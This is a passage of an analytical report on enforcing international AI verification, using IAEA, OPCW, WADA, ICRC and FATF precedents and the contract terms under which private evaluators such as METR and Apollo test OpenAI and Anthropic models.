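The IAEA can demand arbitration under its safeguards agreements, but in practice it responds to a refused inspection by reporting the refusal to governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, notes that the agency cannot act directly. It supplies information to its members and to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

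### From the inspector's report to the Security Council

The procedure comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, and from paragraphs 18 and 19 of the agency's standard safeguards terms.

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states.
2. If the board decides that some action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay. The state cannot postpone this by starting arbitration.
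3. The board can then make two kinds of finding. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. The board can also find that the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons.
4. The board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance, and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board can cut off technical assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it.

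The finding that the agency cannot verify suits a refused inspection because the board does not have to prove what inspectors were not allowed to see. It only has to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it first. However, the board "shall" report non-compliance under the Statute, whereas it "may" report an inability to verify under paragraph 19. Refusing to cooperate can also count as non-compliance in itself, according to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre. It counted only six non-compliance cases up to that year.

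A state can also obstruct inspections by rejecting inspectors. Under the IAEA terms, it may object to any inspector the agency proposes, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated objections impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the board. An AI treaty needs a similar rule, because a state could otherwise reject every engineer who understood its chips.

The board decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. Its three main resolutions against Iran in 2025 and 2026 passed with 19, 21 and 23 votes in favour and three against each time. All three would have failed if the Statute had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes.

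### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The agency's analysis of samples soon suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and inspectors asked to see two sites they thought held nuclear waste. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General invoked the special inspection procedure, which covers places outside routine inspections, and North Korea refused that too.

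On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' warning. On 1 April the board made both findings and reported them to the Security Council, according to the IAEA's published text. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. One day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. But North Korea continued to "frustrate and harass" inspectors into 1994, according to a history published by the United Nations.

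On 10 June 1994 the board took the next step in the procedure and suspended technical assistance to North Korea, except for medical projects. Three days later North Korea left the agency but remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The Security Council welcomed the deal and stressed that the safeguards agreement was still binding, as the IAEA records.

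The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. The board referred the country to the Security Council again in February. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

The vote in April 1993 probably changed little by itself. North Korea had already announced its withdrawal, and it was the United States that could offer reactors and oil. The inspectors' measurements mattered more because they gave other governments a reason to doubt North Korea's declaration. American intelligence agencies were watching the same sites, so Washington would probably have acted without a formal finding, though with a weaker public case.

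An AI treaty with a similar exit would be easier to abuse, because a developer could finish a large training run during a three-month notice period. Drafters could require a departing member to honor any inspection request made before it leaves, and to keep its records for some years afterwards. State A might ignore those duties too, but it could no longer argue that leaving had ended them.

### Iran

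On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), refers to undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019. The board said that Iran had "sanitized" locations and given inaccurate explanations, and found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council once before, in 2006, but this time it put off deciding when to report to the Council.

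Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

| Date | Event | Connection with the board |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran announces a new enrichment site | Iran says it is responding to the finding |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites, and inspectors leave | Begins the day after the finding |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | Follows the finding and the strikes |
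| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how inspections can resume | None |
| Late September 2025 | UN sanctions return | European states use a separate procedure |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement | Same day as a new board resolution |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | None apparent |
| 9 September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council | The report that it postponed in 2025 |

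Two of these events look like direct results of the board's decisions, and both made the inspectors' job harder. DW reported that Iran responded to the June finding by announcing the new site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the November resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement. The resolution had only urged Iran to apply safeguards and asked for information about its uranium.

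There is much less reason to think the finding caused the strikes. Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The finding may have helped Israel justify the attack, and its timing let Iran argue that the agency had served as a pretext. An AI body could face the same accusation if a member attacked a data centre soon after a critical report.

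The sanctions did not depend on the finding either. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant could start "snapback", a process that would restore earlier UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany did so in August 2025, more than a year before the board referred Iran to the Security Council. They had a strong reason not to wait, because the resolution that gave them this power would expire on 18 October. The agency's reports gave them evidence, but they would probably have acted without a formal non-compliance finding.

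### What happened to the duty to report?

The board postponed its report to the Security Council for 15 months. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, speaking also for France, Germany and the United States, called the report a "mandatory obligation". It listed the repeated occasions when the board had held off to give Iran time, and said that cooperation had not improved. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, published by the IAEA, the board again demanded access without referring the matter to the Security Council.

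The Statute does not set a deadline, and no court could order the board to comply. The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, since the states that wanted a referral also wanted talks to succeed. But a verification body cannot rely on the word "shall" alone. An AI treaty could require its director to send a report to every member 14 days after a refused inspection, unless the inspectors have been admitted by then. The council would still decide on penalties, but it could not delay the report.

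By September 2026, Iran was also defending its refusal on legal grounds. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, and pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He said that a non-compliance finding requires evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

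The safety argument is serious for a bombed tunnel but weaker for the rest of Iran's programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the June 2025 strikes did not affect 13 of the 22 declared facilities. Yet in the months before that report, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Temporary impossibility may justify suspending a duty, but it does not obviously excuse a refusal to hand over documents or open an undamaged laboratory. International courts accept an argument from changed circumstances only in exceptional cases. Najafi said that Iran had not suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

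His point about diversion misreads the Statute, which refers to "any non-compliance". The 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate and, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes, it came before the war. The board adopted the referral by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions.

State A could make a similar argument if someone bombed or hacked its data centre. An AI treaty should cover this case. It could require the state to give the body power records and remote camera feeds immediately, and physical access within a fixed time after the danger ends. An outside expert could decide whether the site is safe.

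### A referral meets the veto

A referral puts a dispute before the Security Council but does not oblige it to act. A binding decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

On 17 September 2026, eight days after the board's vote, Russia and China vetoed a proposal, backed by eleven states, to extend the mandate of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Britain compared the veto with Russia's in March 2024, which ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Both vetoes left the sanctions in place but made it harder to find out who was breaking them.

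Sanctions are much weaker in practice than on paper when two large trading partners regard them as void. Russia and China say that the Iran sanctions expired in October 2025 and that the snapback was invalid, while the UK government (2025) says that six reimposed resolutions bind every UN member. The Council committee meant to supervise them had not met once in the year after it was revived, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

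The veto does not apply to procedural votes. In late October the Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, over Russian and Chinese opposition, and then heard from the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Grossi told the members that inspectors had been ready to return for many months.

They were still waiting in November. The agency had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. It proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently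 and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

The veto is a more basic problem for AI, because the United States and China both have one and are home to most of the leading developers. Under the UN Charter, either country would have to abstain from some votes on peacefully settling a dispute to which it is a party, but it could still veto sanctions against itself. The body could report to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can condemn State A and recommend measures, but it cannot order governments to stop trading with State A.

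Drafters could also avoid the problem by using the snapback procedure. The Security Council agreed in 2015 that the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless it voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, but none could veto their return. Under a similar rule for a 30-member AI council, a refused inspection could automatically suspend State A's benefits unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop the suspension. If everyone voted, State A would need 19 allies to keep its benefits, but only ten to block a penalty that required a two-thirds majority.

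Automatic penalties are dangerous when the facts are uncertain, so they are easier to defend for a refused inspection than for a suspected training run. It is usually clear whether the inspectors got in. State A should still have a few days to show that the inspectors went to the wrong address or asked for more than the treaty allows.

### Syria and the loss of voting rights

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the full membership of the OPCW can suspend the rights of a member that fails to fix a compliance problem in time, but only if the executive council recommends it first.

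In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to take away Syria's right to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation. It was the first time they had punished a member in this way.

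Bashar al-Assad's government still did not give a full account. When rebels overthrew it in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found in Syria's declaration were unresolved. The new authorities received the OPCW's director in Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting sites the next month. Syria therefore changed its conduct because it had a new government, almost four years after the vote. The suspension may have helped later, because it gave the new leaders something to regain by cooperating.

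Losing its vote is a mild penalty for a government willing to use sarin. The penalty could matter more in an AI body whose council sets technical standards, because State A's developers would have to follow rules that State A could not help write. Members can also decline to elect a state to the council without making a finding against it. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council this way in 2023.

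### The inspection that nobody requested

The OPCW also has a procedure that seems well suited to suspected hidden sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can go at 12 hours' notice and that the state cannot refuse them. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

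No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, can expect a challenge inspection in return, and looks foolish or malicious if inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has also investigated alleged attacks in other ways, including fact-finding missions to Syria. The lack of requests therefore does not prove that the power is useless, since it may have deterred some cheating. But a power's first use will seem more hostile the longer it has gone unused.

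The timing would also be a problem for an AI body, because the inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Computer records can be deleted in far less time, so an AI treaty should require the state to let inspectors watch every exit and to keep all logs from the moment of the request.

Making surprise visits routine would also help. If the body chose 20 sites a year at random, and its staff could add a few others without naming an accuser, a visit would not be particularly insulting. In the North Korean case, by contrast, the agency's request for a special inspection was so unusual that it started a crisis.

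### Which measures need a basis in the treaty?

The body needs no special permission for unfriendly but lawful acts, such as protesting, calling off a joint conference or ending voluntary technical help. But it needs a legal basis to take away something the state has a right to, like a vote.

| Measure | What the body needs |
|---|---|
| Private protest | Legal capacity to claim |
| Public report of a refusal | Confidentiality rules that allow it |
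| Ending voluntary help | Nothing further |
| Ending help promised by agreement | A treaty clause, or the right to take countermeasures |
| Suspending votes or other rights | An express treaty clause |
| Recommending trade measures | A power to recommend, and members willing to act |
| Ordering trade measures | A treaty that makes the body's decisions binding |

A treaty can easily prevent publication, as the IAEA's terms show. The agency may not publish information obtained through inspections, except for summaries that the board approves and the states concerned accept. The board does release reports on Iran, and it expressly decided to do so in June 2025. To avoid disputes, an AI treaty should let the body publish the date and place of a refusal, and the reason given, without the state's consent. Chip layouts and model weights could stay secret.

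Publication could be especially effective against Developer D, which gave the evaluators the wrong model. The body could withdraw its report that the model was safe and explain why. Customers, insurers and national regulators might then act within days. However, the body would need to have its facts right, and it should give D a short time to respond before announcing anything.

How much pressure the body can exert by withdrawing technical benefits depends on whether the state wants them. North Korea gave up its IAEA membership when the board suspended most of its aid. An AI body could gain leverage over smaller states by offering members free safety testing, shared research or computing time that it could later withhold. A country with its own leading developers would lose little if these benefits were withdrawn.

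Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to recommend collective measures when a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose. In November 2023, they used this power to recommend that states prevent transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. A recommendation is not binding, but it identifies exports for governments to examine and makes a refusal to sell look less like an act of rivalry.

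### Countermeasures by an organisation

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted because it responds to another party's breach and aims to end it. If the body had promised State A access to its test results, for example, it might withhold them until State A admitted the inspectors.

The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations accept that an organisation can take countermeasures, but Article 22 restricts their use against its own members. The measure must be consistent with the organisation's rules, and there must be no other appropriate way to bring the member back into compliance. If the member has broken a duty under the organisation's rules, the rules themselves must provide for countermeasures. State A's duty to admit inspectors would usually be in the founding treaty, so without an express clause the body could not use countermeasures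 against it for refusing inspectors.

A separate inspection agreement might improve the body's position. The body could argue that State A broke the agreement and not the organisation's rules, so it needed no express clause. State A would reply that the articles define those rules broadly enough to include an agreement made under the treaty. If the treaty listed what the body may suspend, it would avoid this argument.

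Articles 51 to 57 cover countermeasures against an organisation, so they apply to measures against a state only by analogy. The conditions resemble those for measures between states. The injured party must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end when the wrongdoer complies. Under these rules the body could pause State A's access to test results, but it could not publish D's trade secrets in response, because publication cannot be undone.

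The same articles also protect the body from its members. State A might stop paying its dues and call this a countermeasure against a leak by an inspector. Under Article 52, whose limits on members closely match those in Article 22, State A would have to show that the organisation's rules allowed this and that it had no better way to complain.

Other members have more freedom to respond than the body does. If State B has never promised to sell chips to State A, it can stop selling them without having to justify this as a countermeasure, though it does need to consider trade law.

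### Making markets and chips depend on certification

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international AI organisation would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government's oversight of civilian AI met agreed standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. A country could be required to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

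The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, for example, a government can stop airlines from flying in if their home country does not meet international safety standards. This approach is attractive for a verification body because it would have to make only one decision. For example, if State A refused an inspection, the body would withdraw State A's certificate, and customs officers in 30 countries would then apply their own laws. The body would not need police, a court judgment or a Security Council vote.

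State A could challenge those laws at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but its case would be against State B, not the body. WTO rules generally forbid members from banning imports and exports or discriminating between similar goods from different members, so State B would have to rely on an exception.

The exception for protecting human life or health is promising. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body objected to how the United States applied a ban on shrimp imports meant to protect sea turtles. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let exporting countries use their own methods of protecting turtles if these were comparably effective. A certification scheme would be easier to defend if it likewise accepted different national systems, offered every country the chance to join and gave reasons for refusing a certificate. An import ban on every product whose supply chain uses AI would be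 much harder to justify, since that could soon mean nearly every product. A ban on the uncertified AI models themselves would be easier to connect with the danger.

State B could also invoke national security. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review such claims and that some of them require a war or another emergency in international relations. A refused inspection might not qualify unless relations had already broken down. The security exception also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, but State B would normally need a Security Council decision to use that ground.

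Members of an AI treaty could agree not to bring WTO complaints about the scheme, but this would not bind countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and most countries joined. This precedent is encouraging, though chemical companies had substitutes to sell and the treaty helped poorer countries pay for them.

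### Who controls the chips?

Trade law may be a smaller obstacle than control of the chip supply. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company supplies machines needed to make them. Without the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments, a certification scheme would have little to withhold. With them, it could put strong pressure on almost any government except those three. If the United States refused an inspection, for example, other members could hardly punish it by cutting off chips that American companies design.

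Other countries could still bar American developers from selling uncertified models to their citizens, as the EU can already do under its own law. But they would have to do without those models, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or chip restrictions.

The governments that control the chips also have their own goals. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricted exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, which affected harmless uses as well as the military ones it was worried about. They suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could allow more sales. A certificate might then work better as a reward than as a punishment. State A would admit inspectors to get chips it could not otherwise buy, and it would lose those deliveries if it later refused them entry.

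This works only if the exporting government follows the body's decisions even when it dislikes the result. If Washington kept refusing chips to a certified rival, or kept supplying an ally that had lost its certificate, other states would conclude after one or two such cases that the certificate was worth little. The treaty could require exporters to honour the certificate and allow only narrow exceptions with published reasons. An exporter that accepted this would give up a good deal of power and would want something in return, such as inspection of its rivals.

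Cutting off new chips also doesn't affect the chips State A already has, which it could run for years. The training job that worried the inspectors might need only a few months. Some verification technology could help, because a device that monitors a chip could in principle also slow it down or turn it off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. State A would be unlikely to install a device that let a single rival shut down its chips, and a shutdown could also affect other users of the data centre, such as a hospital.

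## What can an evaluator do if it is not an intergovernmental organisation?

METR, Apollo Research and most of the other organisations that now examine AI models from inside the companies are private. No states founded them, so they lack nearly everything that the 1949 Bernadotte opinion gave the UN. They have no international legal personality unless states choose to recognise it. They cannot ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion or send it information as an organisation of states can. They also have no immunity, so State A's police could seize an evaluator's laptops with an ordinary search warrant, and Developer D could sue the evaluator for defamation in any court with jurisdiction.

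Private status has some advantages. A private evaluator is a legal person under national law from the day it registers, so it can sue without a host state's decree or a presidential designation. It can publish whatever its contracts and the general law allow, without a vote by a council of governments. It can also apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts applications from non-governmental organisations but not from international organisations. If a European government banned its report, the evaluator could argue that the ban violated its freedom of expression, though it would normally have to lose in the national courts first, which could take years.

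A private body can have real authority over people who have agreed to obey it in order to get something they want, as the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has over sport. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) prefers a treaty-based organisation and argues that non-governmental groups have influence without authority. That is a fair account of open letters such as one of its examples, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause on the most advanced AI systems, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures and shaped the agenda of a British summit but produced no regulation.

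### The foundation that took on Russia

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a foundation under Swiss private law, set up in 1999 and headquartered in Montreal. Governments and the Olympic movement share its funding. Its World Anti-Doping Code sets rules on testing, laboratories and penalties. The International Olympic Committee, the sports federations and the national anti-doping agencies sign the Code, which binds them as a contract.

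States have a separate treaty, the 2005 International Convention against Doping in Sport, adopted under UNESCO. In it, they commit to the Code's principles, but under Article 4 the Code is not an integral part of the convention. WADA therefore has contractual rights against sports bodies but few, if any, against governments.

In 2015 WADA declared Russia's national agency, RUSADA, non-compliant after investigators reported widespread doping with state involvement. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that WADA received the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year. A WADA team went to Moscow in December but left without the data because Russian officials said the team's equipment needed certification under Russian law. The team copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline.

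WADA already had an older copy of the database, which a whistleblower had supplied in 2017. When experts compared the two copies, they found that someone had removed hundreds of suspicious test results. Some of the deletions and alterations dated from December 2018 and January 2019, while WADA was waiting for access.

In December 2019 WADA's executive committee decided to seek four years of penalties. RUSADA disputed the decision, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. On 17 December 2020 the arbitrators held that RUSADA had broken the Code by failing to procure authentic data, but they cut the penalties to two years. During that period Russia lost its flag and anthem at the Olympic Games and world championships, though its athletes could compete as neutrals. The arbitrators also ordered RUSADA to pay WADA about $1.27 million towards the cost of investigating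 the data. An AI body that had to investigate whether D's training records were genuine could cite this order when claiming its own costs.

The Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) was responsible for the authenticity of the laboratory's data because authentic data was a condition of its reinstatement. This was so even though RUSADA did not run the laboratory, which Russia's Investigative Committee had sealed. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had in effect made a sports body responsible for the Russian authorities' actions, without needing a claim against Russia itself.

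WADA did not need Russia's consent at any stage of the case. RUSADA had accepted arbitration when it signed the Code, years before anyone tampered with the database. The penalty did not depend on Russian cooperation either, because the organisers of the Olympics and the world championships had also signed the Code and could enforce it at their own events. Russia cared enough about those events for exclusion to matter. But the arbitration award came almost two years after the team copied the data, and WADA might never have proved that the records were false without the whistleblower's copy.

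### A government that stopped paying

WADA has had much less success against the United States. In April 2024 journalists revealed that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021, and that WADA had accepted China's explanation that the cause was contamination in a hotel kitchen. American officials accused WADA of failing clean athletes. A Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case found WADA's decision reasonable.

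In July 2024, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City under a contract that let the IOC withdraw the Games if the United States did not respect the authority of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The United States still withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA of about $3.6 million, as WADA confirmed in January 2025. WADA's rules allowed it to keep American officials off its board, but it had no obvious way to collect the money. States that join UNESCO's anti-doping convention only "support the principle" that governments and the Olympic movement should fund WADA equally, and WADA is not a party to the convention. An intergovernmental organisation could at least have cited dues required by its founding treaty.

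WADA also has to defend itself in ordinary courts. In August 2025 the Enhanced Games, a competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, filed a competition law suit in New York against WADA and two swimming organisations, seeking up to $800 million. A judge dismissed the case that November. An organisation with immunity might not have had to argue about competition law.

### The Red Cross and the money-laundering lists

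The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in Geneva in 1863, is also private and is an association under the Swiss Civil Code. Yet states have given it many of the rights of an international organisation. The Third Geneva Convention entitles its delegates to visit prisoners of war and interview them without witnesses. The United States extended its 1945 immunities law to the ICRC in 1988, and Switzerland recognised its international legal personality in a 1993 agreement. In 1999 the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to hear a former ICRC interpreter as a witness, because the ICRC has a right to keep its information confidential.

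The ICRC earned this status over more than a century of wartime work, so METR is unlikely to gain it soon. But states could write a private evaluator into an AI treaty and give its staff a right to enter declared data centres, without first turning it into an international organisation. They should also specify what happens if a member refuses entry. Since 2022 the ICRC has repeatedly said that it lacks full access to Ukrainian prisoners of war held by Russia, and it has no tribunal in which to enforce the convention. It also keeps most of its findings confidential in return for access. An AI evaluator could not easily do the same, because publication is usually the main pressure it can apply.

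The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, consists of governments but has no founding treaty. The G7 created it in 1989, and its mandate states that it does not create legal rights or obligations. Three times a year it publishes a "grey list" of countries whose controls have serious gaps and a shorter list of high-risk countries, such as North Korea. Banks and regulators then apply stricter checks under their own national rules.

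Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being on FATF's grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That estimate is large for a body with no treaty, but the effect is hard to isolate because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Pakistan spent four years on the list and tightened its laws before FATF removed it in October 2022.

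FATF relies on governments and banks to act on its list, not on courts to enforce its standards, so it has little need for standing. An AI evaluator could publish a similar list of developers that refuse testing, but a private body's list would have little effect until regulators, insurers or large customers attached consequences to it.

### What have AI companies agreed to?

Evaluators currently get access through contracts and voluntary programmes, and the older contracts gave developers almost complete control over publication. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required written approval before an evaluator published anything and made their own terms confidential. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to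 approve its post.

Anthropic offered better terms that October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for METR and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public without revealing the redacted content.

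In the first big report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than the terms Reuters described. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions existed and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The report still prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

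OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements the company announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire gave them considerably less. NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on a pre-approved list, and one critic pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no settled standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

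In many cases, each member of the evaluation team also needs the company's approval, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If the company keeps rejecting METR's people, METR has no equivalent of the IAEA's board to turn to.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally,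 which may well be the most capable ones.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts as published in 2025 | All publication, and disclosure of the contract's terms | What OpenAI approves in writing |
| Anthropic's lowest tier of access | All publication | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic and METR | Redactions | That redactions exist, and whether its findings depend on them |
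| OpenAI and Apollo | Redactions, staff contacts, confirmation of what staff say | How redactions and missing confirmations limit its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, under protocols set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A month's delay could be reasonable if a report described a security hole the company was still fixing. It would be much harder to justify if the company released the model in the meantime.

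All these arrangements depend on the developer's continued goodwill. Apollo's team has four months inside OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI could decline to renew either agreement without breaching it. Whether a developer can end access early depends on the termination clause, and many service contracts allow either side to terminate at short notice. An evaluator that hopes to return will also hesitate to sue.

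The main remedy that the companies and evaluators have described is publicity. METR can object to a redaction, and Apollo can report that OpenAI would not confirm a statement. OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, which would help evaluators most if someone outside the company made the final decision. These options have some value because both companies want the public's trust, but an objection in a report does not give the evaluator access to a system that the company has closed to it.

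Altman's public promise in September would be a weak basis for a lawsuit. An evaluator would have to show either that he made a definite offer, which it accepted, or that it reasonably relied on his words and lost money as a result. The phrase "employee-like access" leaves many details unspecified, including how many evaluators would get it and for how long. A consumer protection authority could have a better case against a company that misled its customers about outside testing, because the authority would not need a contract.

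### The withheld model as a breach of contract

Suppose Developer D had deceived a private evaluator that it had a contract with. If the contract promised access only to "selected models", as some of OpenAI's agreements do, D could argue that it had selected the weaker model. The false records would still breach the contract if D had promised accurate ones.

The evaluator might have lost little money. OpenAI, for example, offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline. If D had paid the full cost of the test, a court might award only nominal damages, even though the report was useless. An evaluator that refused D's money would have a larger claim. For example, a team of six working for four months, at $25,000 per person per month, would cost $600,000. The evaluator's reputation would also suffer, but that damage would be hard to measure because the evaluator would have to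 show which donors or clients it had lost.

An order to hand over the real model would be more useful. Courts are more willing to order a single, clearly defined act than months of cooperation. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a shop open, partly because the courts might have had to keep supervising the business. By analogy, the evaluator should ask for one identified model and its training logs, delivered to a secure room on a given day, rather than an order that D "cooperate fully", which would be much harder to get. The evaluator could also ask the judge to stop D from advertising the old report.

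D might sue first to stop the evaluator from telling anyone. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 make both the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work confidential. Under similar terms, saying that D has a stronger model might break the contract even if it is true. American courts are reluctant to ban publication in advance, but they do enforce promises of secrecy. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a man from suing newspapers that had named him after promising not to. English courts recognise a public interest defence for exposing wrongdoing, although a disclosure to a regulator is easier to defend than one to the press.

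The evaluator would face less legal risk if it reported the matter to the authorities. A 2016 US law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It would probably not protect a report to an international verification body. Laws that protect whistleblowing employees may not help either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of developers, and an evaluator with "employee-like access" is still not an employee. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on an outside investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

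A lawsuit by a public authority could lead to the disclosure of an evaluator's files. One of OpenAI's published clauses allows disclosures required by law or court order, as long as the other party tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents. In a similar case against D, the state could ask the court to order the evaluator to produce its notes. The evaluator would not have to bring its own claim or prove financial loss.

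### Could someone else enforce the contract?

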